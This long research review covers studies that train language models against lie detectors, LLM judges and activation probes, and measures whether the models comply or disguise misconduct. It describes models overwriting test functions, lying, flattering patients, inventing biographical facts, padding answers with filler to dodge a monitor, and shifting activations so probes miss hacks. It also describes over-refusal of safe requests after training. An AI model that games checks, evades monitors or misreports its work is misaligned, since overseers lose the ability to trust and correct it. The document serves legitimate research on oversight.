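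The same problem affected the language models. Nandi and colleagues ran 1,680 sessions in which Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 either bought shares or acted as market makers. They did not instruct either model to manipulate the market. The only alerts came from self-matches, in which an account's new order trades with its own earlier order. When Sonnet acted as a market maker without a gate, it self-matched in 10 of 30 sessions, and in 2 of 30 when its prompt included a one-sentence reminder about conduct. Haiku self-matched in only 3 of 240.

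The gate produced no alerts only because it rejects any order that would match another order from the same account. The models still submitted such orders, and the gate stopped 16 of Sonnet's. The gate also reduced Sonnet's completed two-way trading by about 15%, mostly by limiting how many prices it could quote at once. The reminder had no detectable effect on Sonnet's trading volume. It reduced Haiku's volume without a detectable fall in alerts.

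Nandi and colleagues also asked Sonnet to design strategies that would evade the rules, and it refused in all 240 rounds. This test covered only one model and one prompt, and the automated search found such strategies without any language model.

### How much a cap can prevent

A cap limits the orders a spoofer can display, even if nobody recognises the spoofing. In a comparison of the best strategies from all the searches, a cap at twice the usual quantity reduced the gain by 37% to 44%, and one at the usual quantity by 59% to 67%. When Nandi and colleagues assumed that only orders near the best price affect other traders, the looser cap helped less, reducing the gain by 16% under the strong response, by 24% for Intel and not at all for Microsoft.

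The stricter cap did more against manipulation but almost completely shut out two of the honest market makers. The looser cap was easier on most honest traders, though a market maker that left its orders waiting for longer lost 31% of its trading volume, with no detectable change in profit. Another control, which blocked new orders from traders who cancelled too often, caused most of the large market maker's losses. Together with the looser cap, it cut that market maker's volume by 75% over a simulated hour.

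How much manipulation a cap on order size prevents, and how much profit a spoofer loses by disguising its orders, both depend on whether large orders move prices more than small ones. Nandi and colleagues tested this in ABIDES, the simulator Byrd used, where prices change only through the actions of other simulated traders. Displaying six times the usual quantity moved the price no further after one second than displaying the usual quantity. Fabre and Challet found that larger orders did move prices more on Coinbase. If ABIDES is closer to the truth, a spoofer could make its orders smaller without losing much profit, and a cap would prevent little manipulation.

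Both studies found that orders well away from the best price had much less effect. A spoofer who hides by moving orders further back should therefore lose much of the gain, whichever study is right about size. An exchange could also reduce the effect of fake orders directly by concealing part of the order book, one of the remedies Wang describes.

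## What happened when language models were trained against detectors

Unlike a spoofer, a language model can often disguise its misconduct without giving up any reward. Two studies trained language models against detectors and measured the models' behaviour separately, which helps show whether the models complied or only disguised their misconduct.

### Rewarding lies that escape the detector

AI companies often train models on people's ratings of their answers. A hurried rater may prefer a pleasing lie to the truth, and raters who take the time to check answers cost more. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) studies a compromise in which a lie detector decides which answers the careful raters check.

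Cundy and Gleave built a dataset of about 65,000 conversations. In each one, an AI assistant receives some background facts and a question, and the dataset includes an honest and a deceptive answer. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The honest answer describes the incident and the deceptive one denies it. They count an answer as deceptive only if it directly contradicts the background facts.

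Their detector was a linear probe, trained on 5% of the conversations. They then gave each answer a reward:

- 2 for a lie that the detector missed
- 1 for the truth
- −1 for a lie that the detector flagged

An undetected lie earns the highest reward because the hurried rater prefers it. Cundy and Gleave simulated the raters with a standard formula that turns the difference between two rewards into the chance of preferring one answer. According to *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), a summary of the study, the raters preferred an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time, and the truth to a detected lie 88% of the time. Cundy and Gleave trained a reward model to predict these preferences, then used it to score the answers of the language model they were training. The detector therefore affected training only through the preference labels.

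### When lying should stop paying

Suppose the detector catches a share *p* of lies, however the model words them. The average lie then earns

2(1 − *p*) − *p* = 2 − 3*p*

The truth earns 1, so lying stops paying once *p* exceeds one third.

Random checks would also deter lying if the developer checked more than a third of all answers. In one of Cundy and Gleave's examples, 10% of 120,000 answers are lies, and a cheaply trained detector catches 80% of them. Training that detector and reviewing everything it flags takes 18,000 careful checks. The same number of random checks would catch only 15% of the lies, and a lie would still earn an average reward of 1.55.

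In the experiments, a detection rate of one third was far too low to deter lying. Models trained by reinforcement learning lied in more than 85% of their answers when the detection rate was below about 70 to 75%, and in less than 25% when it was above 80%.

The calculation fails because the detector does not catch all lies equally often. Suppose it catches 70% of lies overall but only 5% of those with a certain evasive wording. A lie is then worth −0.1 on average, but one with that wording is worth 1.85. The detector used in training missed almost all of the lies that the trained models told.

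The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), is well suited to finding such wording. The model writes a group of answers to each question, eight in this study, and training reinforces the ones that score above the group's average. Suppose a group contains four honest answers, three detected lies and one undetected lie. If the reward model scores them correctly, each honest answer gets 1, each detected lie −1 and the undetected lie 2, so the average is 0.375. The undetected lie is 1.625 above the average and each honest answer is 0.625 above it, so training reinforces the lie most strongly. Gupta and Joshi note that GRPO amplifies whatever a checker accepts, including answers it accepts by mistake.

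### Why better detectors produced honest models

An undetected lie earns a reward of 2 even if the detector catches 95% of lies, so a better detector does not remove the incentive to evade it. Cundy and Gleave argue that a better detector makes undetected lies too rare for the reward model to learn what they have in common. Their preference data had 58,500 pairs of answers, each with one lie. A detector that catches 60% of lies misses about 23,400 of these, while one that catches 95% misses only about 2,900.

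They tested this with a stronger reward model, which learned directly from the rewards and so had a clear label for every undetected lie. With this model, the detector had to catch about 75% of lies before training produced honest models, against about 60% with the ordinary reward model in the same comparison. The stronger model also recognised fewer undetected lies as detection improved, from about 55% at a detection rate of 70% to about 35% at 88%. Cundy and Gleave doubt that this decline fully explains why lying became less common, because lying fell further over the same range, from about 90% of answers to about 25%.

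Critics of penalties argued that misconduct increases reward, that the detector has gaps, and that the agent can find them. The first two premises still hold for the honest models here, but these models seem unable to find the gaps. A better reward model or more data could therefore bring the lying back. Cundy and Gleave expect larger models to learn from fewer examples, which would make evasion easier, but they also found that probes detect lies better in larger models. Their experiments with models of one, three and eight billion parameters showed no clear trend with size.

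### Exploration and KL regularisation

Cundy and Gleave also trained models by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses the fixed pairs of answers rather than answers the model writes during training. At realistic detection rates, these models lied less than 25% of the time. Across all detection rates, they lied about half as often as the GRPO models.

Lying under DPO also rose gradually as the detector got worse, roughly in line with how often the simulated raters preferred the lie. This suggests that the models learned how often raters preferred lies in general, but not which lies the detector would miss. However, methods like DPO usually produce somewhat less capable models than methods that let the model explore.

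When GRPO was used with a mediocre detector, which had a detection rate of about 68%, raising the KL regularisation weight from 0 to 0.5 cut lying from as much as 95% of answers to about 25%. With very little regularisation, the answers became dishonest and nearly all followed a single template. The KL weight mattered much less at a detection rate of about 91%. The reduction in lying also depended on a reference model that seldom lied.

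### When the detector's verdict is final

In the main experiment, false alarms did not count against honest answers, because a careful rater would correct them. An ordinary penalty lacks this safeguard. Cundy and Gleave ran a preliminary version without the careful raters, in which an honest answer also earned −1 if the detector flagged it.

The results were similar at detection rates between 50% and 90%, but lying increased again above 90%. The detector could catch that many lies only by flagging more of the honest answers too, and Cundy and Gleave suggest that these false alarms gave the reward model extra information about how the detector works. The increase came mainly from one trained model, so it is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that lowering a detector's threshold always makes a penalty safer.

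The study has two limits that could make its honest models look better than they are. It did not measure how useful the answers were. It also counted an answer as a lie only if it contradicted the background facts, so a model that switched from denying bad news to leaving it out could count as honest.

### Three tasks with flawed rewards

Cundy and Gleave deliberately rewarded undetected lies. Wong and colleagues instead gave Qwen3-4B, a small language model, three tasks with flawed rewards and let it discover the misconduct on its own.

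| Task | Reward | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 3 for passing the tests, 0.5 for code that compiles | Overwriting the function that runs the tests |
| Medical chat | 1 for agreeing with a physician, 0.5 for agreeing with a patient's mistaken suggestion | Sycophancy |
| Biography | Points for detail, accuracy and quality, with detail counted twice | Inventing facts |

The researchers trained with GRPO and ran every experiment with ten random seeds, which change the order of the training data. They also measured the misconduct in each task themselves. In the coding task, for example, they ran the original tests on every answer.

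Wong and colleagues' earlier report on the coding task, *Steering RL Training*, found that the model hacked or tried to hack in only 0.09% of answers before training. In the later study, the model learned to hack in all ten runs without a detector. They count a run as hacked if hacks come to outnumber correct answers, or if the model's coding collapses.

They first tried two basic detectors on the coding task: a probe trained on examples of deception from other tasks, and an LLM judge given a general description of reward hacking that did not mention this loophole. Each flagged answer lost 3 points, as much as a correct solution earned, but the model still hacked in most runs.

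### Why random errors did less damage

For comparison, Wong and colleagues simulated detectors by randomly flipping some of the true labels. A model cannot learn to evade such a detector, because the detector's errors follow no pattern. Simulated detectors with 70% or 90% accuracy prevented hacking and preserved the model's coding ability at least as well as real detectors of equal or higher accuracy.

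Part of the explanation is simple arithmetic. When hacking usually took off, about 35% of honest attempts solved the problem. With a simulated detector that is 90% accurate, the average rewards are:

- hacking: 0.5 + 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.80
- an honest attempt: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25

The table applies the same calculation to the other detectors, using the error rates that Wong and colleagues measured before training.

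| Detector | Hacks flagged | Innocent answers flagged | Reward for hacking | Reward for an honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Simulated, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Judge, 86% accurate | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |
| Probe, 76% accurate | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |

Hacking would have been the better choice against the probe even if the model had never learned to evade it. This is hard to see from overall accuracy because the real detectors' errors are mostly missed hacks. The judge is nearly as accurate as the best simulated detector, but it misses a third of the hacks, compared with a tenth for the simulated detector.

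The comparison between the judge and the 70% detector is better evidence of evasion. On these figures, the 70% detector creates a much stronger incentive to hack than the judge does. Yet the 70% detector did no worse in training, so the judge must have become less effective once training began.

In a theoretical analysis, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that when a checker's verdict determines the whole reward, random errors slow learning without changing its outcome, as long as the detection rate exceeds the false-positive rate. A penalty has to meet a higher standard, because it must also outweigh what the model gains from hacking. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) disputes that training tolerates errors well, partly because real checkers follow fixed rules, so studies that flip labels at random model them poorly.

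### How the models evaded detection

Wong and colleagues investigated what the judge was missing by having a language model list features of the answers, then checking which features were associated with missed hacks. When training penalised hacks the judge caught, the hacks came with more explanation and with output that made the tampering look like routine testing. An explanation followed the code in 5% of hacks when training used no detector and in 29% when it used the judge.

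The model also admitted flaws in its code less often. The share of hacks with a comment admitting that the code was broken, inefficient or unfinished was 42% without a detector and 6% with the judge. The judge was more likely to catch hacks with such comments, so the model had an incentive to omit them. But each feature was only weakly related to the judge's mistakes, so no single feature explains the evasion.

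The probe failed in two stages. The model first produced hacks that the probe would have missed from the start. After hacking had become common, the model's activations also shifted so that the probe gave lower scores. This shift happened even though the penalty was only part of the reward and gave the model no gradient through the probe. Nanda had considered this kind of penalty safer, and it may still be.

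### Judges that took no part in training

A developer might try to detect evasion by keeping a second judge out of training. Wong and colleagues tested this on three of the runs trained against Qwen3 235B by also scoring the answers with three other judges.

| Judge | Fall in accuracy during training |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B, used in training | 43 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 34 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 33 points |
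| GLM 5.1 | 30 points |

The model had learned to fool judges it had never trained against. With only three runs, the estimates are rough, and the true fall for GLM 5.1 could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 48 points. All four judges also used the same prompt, which may have given them some of the same weaknesses. Even so, the result suggests that an ensemble of language models, or a judge held back for evaluation, won't automatically make different mistakes.

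Stronger judges held up better when Wong and colleagues used them in training. Before training, GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B each caught about 67% of hacks, with a false-positive rate of about 4%. But models trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason before giving its score helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 worse.

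A probe trained on the actual misconduct also did much better than the basic one. Wong and colleagues collected hacks from three runs without a detector and trained a new probe on them. When they repeated those three runs with a penalty from this probe, no run hacked and the model's activations did not shift. The probe also suppressed hacking with seven new seeds, but in those runs the activations shifted about as much as with the basic probe.

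This is close to Byrd's approach. *Steering RL Training* had found something similar in a smaller experiment. A probe trained on known hacks prevented hacking in all three runs, while the model hacked in one of three runs with a simulated detector that was 90% accurate. Random errors are therefore not always better than systematic ones. In this experiment, a detector with many examples of the relevant hack did better.

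### Strong penalties, weak penalties and screening

Wong and colleagues varied the size of the penalty, the detector's threshold, and whether the penalty was fixed or rose with the score. When the penalty was small or the detector seldom flagged anything, the model hacked without evading the detector. At its strictest threshold, for instance, the basic probe caught only 13% of hacks.

Stronger penalties reduced hacking but caused larger shifts in the model's activations. The most extreme version doubled the penalty and made it proportional to the probe's score, so almost every answer lost some reward. In 40% of those runs, the model ended up giving only wrong answers.

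GRPO helps to explain this collapse. Once most answers in a group have lost reward, a trivial or meaningless answer that avoids the penalty can score above the group's average. Training then reinforces it, and such answers come to dominate. Collapse was rare, affecting 12 of the study's 670 runs, two of which used a different way of rewarding partly correct code.

Screening drops flagged answers from training without penalising them, so training puts less pressure on the model to evade the detector. It brought no benefit with judges. With probes, it completely prevented the shift in activations, but in some runs the model still hacked in ways that the probe had missed from the beginning.

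Screening also gives the model less incentive to stop hacking. Even when Wong and colleagues used the true labels to remove every hack, the model learned to hack in four of ten runs. The labels counted an answer as a hack only if it overwrote the test function and failed to solve the problem, so answers that overwrote the function but also contained a correct solution stayed in training and earned the full reward. The model therefore learned to tamper with the tests, and later did so without solving the problem.

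In *Steering RL Training*, penalising true hacks kept hacking at about zero, while screening let it rise to 0.9%. A developer who screens may therefore need to remove the preparatory steps as well as the completed violation. In the trading example, this would mean dropping sequences with large fake orders even when the agent failed to profit from them.

### Easier problems

Wong and colleagues also trained the model on easier coding problems. It initially solved about 20% of the problems in the standard set and 49% of those in the easier one. Without a detector, the model hacked in every run on the standard set but in only 60% of runs on the easier set, where hacking also began about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of training on the easier set made almost no difference, so the model was not just taking longer to start hacking.

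The earlier arithmetic suggests why. Let *s* be the share of honest attempts that succeed, and suppose a detector with random errors has accuracy *a*. With the standard penalty, honest work pays better than hacking when

*a* > 1 − *s*/2

The detector must be more than 90% accurate if the model solves 20% of the problems, but only about 76% accurate if the model solves 49%. A developer can therefore make honesty more attractive without improving the detector, by giving the model problems it can solve.

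### Results in medical chat and biographies

Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to the other two tasks. They lowered the detectors' thresholds, replaced some difficult examples with easier ones, and used a stronger judge. With the probes, they switched from penalties to screening.

In medical chat, the basic probe had no effect on sycophancy. The improved probe cut it by 22 percentage points, to the level of models trained without the loophole, but lowered medical accuracy by about one point. The improved judge reduced sycophancy equally well, with no measurable downside.

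The probe performed poorly, catching 75% of sycophantic answers at the new threshold but also flagging 48% of the others. These false positives would be a serious problem for a penalty, but screening only discards the flagged answers, which leaves the model with fewer examples to learn from. The task also favoured honesty, because a correct answer always received twice the reward of a sycophantic one.

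The biography task was harder. The table shows average scores between 0 and 1. The accuracy score is the share of claims that a Wikipedia article supported.

| Training | Detail | Accuracy | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Without the loophole | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| With the loophole, no detector | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Basic judge | 0.93 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| Improved judge | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
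| Basic probe | 0.93 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Improved probe | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.37 |

The improved judge stopped the model from filling its biographies with invented facts. The model also became more accurate than it had been before training, though much less accurate than when it trained without the loophole. The improved probe reduced hacking by only nine percentage points. The November 2026 paper by Wong and colleagues therefore makes a more modest claim than an abstract for an earlier version of the study, which reported that better detectors reduced hacking to 0% in these two tasks.

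### What the researchers recommend

Both studies advise developers to favour detectors that catch most of the misconduct. Cundy and Gleave recommend a detection rate above 90%, a training method with little exploration, strong KL regularisation towards an honest model, and a separate detector to check for evasion. Wong and colleagues recommend:

- testing judges for robustness and for errors that differ from one another, as well as for accuracy
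- using larger judges
- training probes on examples from the task itself, where this is practical
- accepting more false alarms in order to catch more hacks
- screening flagged answers instead of penalising them when the detector is a probe
- including easier problems in training

Some of this advice is hard to follow. Developers use reinforcement learning because exploration makes models more capable, and Cundy and Gleave note that developers have recently trained reasoning models with weaker and weaker KL regularisation. Wong and colleagues used a KL weight of 0.001, compared with Cundy and Gleave's default of 0.1. The two studies' rewards differ too much for a direct comparison, but weak regularisation may be one reason evasion was so common in the coding runs.

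Accepting more false alarms also has risks. It may have encouraged lying in Cundy and Gleave's preliminary experiment, and in one of Wong and colleagues' runs it led a model that never hacked to learn to evade the probe. Wong and colleagues found that no method completely prevented hacking without making the model worse at its task, and they say that better detectors do not replace careful task design.

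### Mostly disguise, and no clear displacement

The table classifies the main results. In some runs, the model continued the misconduct without hiding it because the penalty for being detected was too small.

| Experiment | Result |
|---|---|
| Lies, GRPO, detection rate below about 70% | Disguise |
| Lies, GRPO, detection rate above about 80% | Mostly compliance |
| Lies, DPO, realistic detection rates | Mostly compliance |
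| Coding, basic judge | Mostly disguise |
| Coding, basic probe | Open misconduct, then disguise |
| Coding, weak penalties | Open misconduct |
| Coding, strongest graded penalty | Collapse in 40% of runs |
| Coding, probe trained on the same hack | Compliance, but with shifted activations in new runs |
| Coding, screening with true labels | Open misconduct in 4 of 10 runs |
| Medical chat, improved judge or probe | Compliance |
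| Biography, improved judge | Compliance, with some loss of accuracy |
| Biography, improved probe | Misconduct, possibly disguised |

None of these results clearly shows displacement, but the experiments gave it little opportunity to occur. Each of Wong and colleagues' tasks had one main loophole. A coding model could tamper with the test function in several ways but had no obvious second kind of cheating to switch to.

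The biography probe caught 68% of hacks in a fixed dataset but only about 30% of those that appeared as hacking increased rapidly in training. Even so, the model had not moved to a different violation. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) supplied the probe's training examples, which label invented names, dates and citations, and the biographies contained much the same sort of invention.

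The fall in detection could have several causes. The inventions in training may have differed from those in the fixed dataset, even without any pressure to evade. Training may have favoured inventions that the probe missed, or the model's activations may have changed. The probe was also weak from the start. At the threshold that caught 68% of hacks, it flagged 32% of innocent biographies. If that false-positive rate held during training, a detection rate of 30% would be no better than guessing.

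Wong and colleagues could separate these explanations by applying the same probe to biographies from the same stage of a training run without a detector. If the probe also caught about 30% of those hacks, the screening or penalty would not be the cause. If it caught a far larger share, the model trained with the detector had probably learned to evade the probe. They could then have the original model read the evasive biographies to see whether the change was in the text or in the activations.

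A test for displacement would need a task with several kinds of misconduct and a detector trained on only some of them. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a suitable set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. EleutherAI trained models to use some of the exploits and then looked for the others, but did not train against a detector. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models became more likely to use exploits they had not been trained on, but Qwen models did so only when the prompt explicitly asked them to hack. Wong and colleagues used a Qwen model, so they might have seen little displacement even in a task with more loopholes.

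## Does a quiet detector show that the misconduct has stopped?

Wong and colleagues could tell evasion from compliance because they ran the original tests on every answer. If a developer has only the detector and it stops flagging misconduct, the agent may have stopped misbehaving or may be committing violations the detector misses. A fall in prosecutions for market manipulation is ambiguous in the same way.

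### The same score, very different behaviour

Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, on short programming problems. Each problem had a visible test, which determined the reward, and two more tests that they kept out of training. The easiest way to cheat was to write a program that returned the output the visible test expected. Zhou and Tao counted a program as a hack if it passed the visible test but failed at least one of the others.

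Two of their detectors rely on the fact that a model can settle on a hardcoded answer before doing any real reasoning. They cut off the model's reasoning partway, have the model answer four times from that point, and measure how often those answers match its final answer. One detector does this at five points in the reasoning, and the other does it only after the first quarter. The third is a probe trained on hacks from an earlier run.

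Before training, all three detectors passed the same test on 256 answers, half of which were hacks. Their AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random hack above a random honest answer, was between 0.73 and 0.78, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. An LLM judge scored 0.505, so Zhou and Tao left it out.

They then trained three models with each detector, changing only the random seed, and tested 128 answers from each model at the end.

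| Detector in the penalty | Typical score at the end | Share of hacks in each run |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Practically 0 | 95%, 97%, 96% |
| Early answers, five points | 0 | 16%, 94%, 88% |
| Early answers, one point | 0 | 93%, 13%, 9% |

A single run without a penalty ended with 98% hacks. The two early-answer detectors had a median score of zero in all six runs, although the share of hacks ranged from 9% to 94%. The average score was not a reliable indicator either. With the one-point detector, the run with the highest share of hacks had the lowest average score, 0.02, compared with 0.13 and 0.15 in the other two runs.

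The models that hacked had learned to begin with filler. In one run, all 128 answers opened with nearly the same sentence about reading the tests carefully, and 119 of the 120 hacks still hardcoded the visible test. The filler delayed the answer past the point that the detector checked. The penalty made this easy because it applied only to answers that settled earlier than their group's average. Once every answer in a group opened with filler, none of them lost any reward.

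In the runs with few hacks, between 42% and 56% of answers failed even the visible test. Longer training might also have led to more hacking in these runs, since one of the other runs began hacking heavily only at step 96 of 120. Three runs per detector are enough to show that both outcomes can occur with the same score, but too few to show how often each occurs or which detector is better. Zhou and Tao also used very weak KL regularisation, which makes evasion more likely.

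### A probe read in the wrong place

The probe failed because it was read at a different position in training than in testing. Zhou and Tao had tested it on the model's activations at the end of the code. During training, the software first added a question asking whether the model had responded truthfully, along with the answer "Yes", and read the probe after that. The score there stayed at about one billionth throughout training, so the penalty was almost constant and the models trained much as they would have without a detector.

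*Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) describes a similar problem in training a model to write practice tasks. A probe can classify held-out examples well and still give almost the same reward to everything the current model produces.

A developer could catch Zhou and Tao's mistake before training by running known hacks and honest answers through the exact software used in training and checking that the two groups score differently. A score already at zero on the first step should also raise suspicion, because training has not yet had time to change the model.

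### Two ways to lower a score

A detector that works at first can stop working during training. How likely this is depends on whether the penalty changes the reward or goes directly into the training loss.

Suppose a model hacks in 40% of its answers, and the detector gives hacks a score of 0.9 and honest answers 0.1. The average score is 0.42. It falls to 0.1 if the model stops hacking, but also if the model keeps hacking just as often and its activations change so that hacks score 0.1.

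Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, separate these two effects mathematically. If *π*(*y*) is the probability of an answer *y* and *s*(*y*) is its score, a small training step changes the average score by

∑ *s*(*y*) × [change in *π*(*y*)] + ∑ *π*(*y*) × [change in *s*(*y*)]

The left-hand sum is the change in behaviour, where the model gives high-scoring answers less often, and the right-hand sum is the change in measurement, where the same answers get different scores. A penalty in the reward pushes training only towards the change in behaviour. If the penalty is in the loss and the software differentiates through the detector, training also pushes directly towards lower scores for the same answers.

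Even when the penalty is in the reward, training still changes the network that produces the activations the detector scores. The scores can therefore shift as a side effect, as they did in some of Wong and colleagues' runs. The model can also learn to write text that scores lower, as Zhou and Tao's models did.

### A detector prepared before the misconduct

In *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu compared the two kinds of penalty. They wanted a detector ready before a model began to misbehave, so they could not collect examples from the misbehaving model and had another language model write solutions to coding problems instead. Some solutions used an exploit, some considered one and rejected it, and some never mentioned one. They ran these texts through GPT-OSS-20B, which almost never hacked, and trained the detector on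 the resulting activations.

The detector, called RET, compresses the model's activations so far into a short list of numbers, one of which gives the hacking score. When tested on a later version of the model that had learned to hack through reinforcement learning, RET flagged all 278 hacked answers and 14 of the 275 others. Ten of those 14 contained passages about exploits.

They then repeated the reinforcement learning with RET, for 720 steps and with three seeds. When they used it to adjust the reward, they deducted 4 points for each flagged passage, and a heavily flagged answer also lost the 4 points for passing the tests. Hacking stayed near zero in all three runs, and the models solved more unseen problems honestly than models trained without a detector. An ordinary linear probe did equally well.

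Penalties in the loss were much less reliable. Ustaomeroglu and Qu tried two versions of RET and two simpler detectors, each with three seeds. Hacking eventually took hold in ten of the twelve runs.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu ran the 278 known hacks through the trained models. After training with the adjusted reward, RET still flagged nearly all of them. The detectors used in the loss flagged none, even in the two runs where hacking had stayed rare. A silent detector therefore did not show whether a model was hacking.

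RET may still have had the information it needed. In the version that failed with all three seeds, hacking passages still scored higher than honest ones almost every time (AUROC about 0.99), but the scores had fallen below the threshold. A lower threshold might have restored the alarms, though Ustaomeroglu and Qu did not test whether this would have kept hacking down for longer.

This replay test used old answers, so it cannot show that RET would recognise new kinds of hack written by the trained models. The researchers also looked at the later model's answers when they chose one of the detector's thresholds, so the detector was not entirely prepared in advance.

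### What a new probe can recover

If the original probe stops working, a developer can train another one on the changed model. Fel and colleagues, most of whom work at Goodfire, distinguish five levels of monitoring by how much the developer has to replace.

| Level | What the developer uses | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original probe | Information still encoded much as before |
| 2 | A new linear probe on the same layer | Information encoded in a new direction |
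| 3 | A new non-linear probe on the same layer | Information that no linear probe can read |
| 4 | A new probe on another layer | Information that is easier to read elsewhere in the network |
| 5 | A different model | Signs of misconduct in the text, whatever the original model encodes |

They tested this with a game in which a language model combines numbers to reach a target. The prompt gave a range containing the target, and a file the model was told not to open contained the exact number. The target was always the lowest number in the range, so the model could learn to earn the full reward without the file. With no penalty, the share of attempts in which it opened the file rose from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Every version of the probe penalty almost eliminated this behaviour, including the one that differentiated through the probe.

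When the penalty was differentiable, the original probe's accuracy at recognising forbidden file access fell from 98% to 57%, not much better than guessing. With the other versions of the penalty, it was between 87% and 90%. A new linear probe was 97% to 98% accurate in every case.

Libon and colleagues report a similar recovery in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026). They put a harmfulness probe into the training loss of models that complied with harmful requests. When they kept the probe fixed, the loss fell to zero but the models went on complying. When they updated the probe after every training step, harmful answers became much rarer, and a new linear probe could recognise harmfulness about as well as before training. However, many of the remaining answers were broken text. One model, when asked how to make a bomb, gave a recipe for a chicken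 dish that was "the bomb".

The claim in that title holds for a new probe but not for the original one. Fel and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that the original probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates. On one model it was 0.30 after 400 updates, so the probe tended to score harmful answers as safer than harmless ones. New linear probes still reached an AUROC of at least 0.83. These results come from one seed per setting.

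Another option is to have an untouched copy of the original model read the text and supply the score. Training then cannot lower the score by changing the activations the probe reads. With this method, the original probe also still worked on the trained models, with an AUROC of about 0.85 after 400 updates on one model and 1,000 on another. The detector correctly showed that harmful answers had almost disappeared, but the models now answered only 40% and 58% of safe requests, and responded to harmful ones with long moralising speeches or repeated refusals. A developer would need a separate measure of usefulness to notice these problems.

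### How information moves away from a probe

Fel and colleagues explain the failure of the original probe with a small linear network. Here is the simplest case, with invented numbers.

A network predicts a value from a useful input *c* and an unwanted input *u*. In a bird classifier, *c* could be the shape of the bird and *u* the background. The two inputs are unrelated, and each has mean 0 and variance 1. In the training data the correct value is *c* + 2*u*. The network has two hidden units, A and B, and starts with a perfect solution:

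A = *c*, B = *u*, output = A + 2B

The developer finds *u* in unit B and blocks that unit, which has the same effect as an extremely strong penalty on a probe that reads B. The output is now just *c*, which is too low by 2*u*. Training can reduce this error only through unit A. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first step changes the weight of *u* in A by

0.1 × (A's weight in the output) × (average of *u* × 2*u*) = 0.1 × 1 × 2 = 0.2

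Unit A becomes *c* + 0.2*u*. Training continues until the output is *c* + 2*u* again. A then contains *c* and *u* in the ratio 1 to 2. A probe on the blocked unit still reads zero, but the network relies on *u* as much as before. A new linear probe would detect *u* in A, with a correlation of about 0.89. The developer could block A too, but would also lose the useful input.

The move begins with the first step, no matter how precisely the developer blocks the original signal. Its speed depends on how much *u* helps with the task. If the correct value were just *c*, blocking B would leave no error for *u* to correct, and nothing would push *u* into A. This may help explain why penalties worked so well in the number game, where an honest strategy could earn the full reward.

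#### When refitting makes the problem harder to see

A developer could keep refitting the probe and blocking whatever it finds, but this can push the information into a form that no linear probe can detect. Suppose *c* and *u* are each +1 or −1, and a unit stores their product *cu*. The product is positive as often when *u* is +1 as when it is −1, so *u* can't be inferred from the product alone. A later layer that also receives *c* can recover *u* by multiplying the two, because *c* × *cu* = *u*.

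Fel and colleagues observed an approximate version of this in a small non-linear network. When they refitted the block every 20 steps or less often, a linear probe explained at least 90% of the variation in *u*. When they refitted it every 10 steps or more often, the linear probe explained at most 1.4%, while a non-linear probe explained 99%. The network's accuracy was still 80%, though it could have reached only 65% without *u*.

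Nanda predicted that frequent retraining would produce a model that no probe could read, but also suggested that non-linear probes might work where linear ones failed. The experiment supports the second idea. However, no retraining interval is safe in general, because in another version of the network, refitting every 20 steps was enough to hide *u* from linear probes. In the harmfulness experiments, non-linear probes did only slightly better than linear ones, so there was little sign of this problem.

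### Which checks are worth paying for

Replaying known violations through the trained model takes little work. Ustaomeroglu and Qu needed 553 labelled answers and no further training. If the detector misses violations it used to catch, a lack of detections is no evidence that the misconduct has stopped. Even if it still catches them, the model may have learned a new form of misconduct.

Training a new probe requires access to the model's activations and enough labelled examples. Libon and colleagues used 1,500 in their harmfulness experiments. The probe can show that a model still distinguishes harmful text from harmless text, but a model also needs that distinction to refuse harmful requests, so the result doesn't show whether the model is misbehaving. To find that out, the developer has to run the new probe on the model's own recent answers and check some of the classifications another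 way.

Tests held out of training measure behaviour directly. In one of Zhou and Tao's runs, 86 of the 113 answers counted as hacks did not simply hardcode the visible test, and Zhou and Tao do not know what the model was doing in them. Some may have been honest mistakes. The held-out tests still exposed the failures, without anyone having to recognise the method.

A check that looks for known exploits lacks this advantage. In a separate experiment, Ustaomeroglu and Qu used RET to adjust a hacking model's activations while it wrote. Another language model reviewed the answers. By its count, tampering with the test system fell from 24 of 64 answers to none, but some answers still hardcoded the expected results. One program counted how often the tests had called it and returned the right strings in order. A developer who counted only tampering would miss the hardcoding. The hardcoding is not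 clear evidence of displacement, though, because the model may have hardcoded some answers without the adjustment too.

The main drawback of held-out tests is that the developer cannot also use them to improve training. Zhou and Tao could have made hardcoding harder by rewarding models for passing all three tests, but then they would have had no tests left to detect it.

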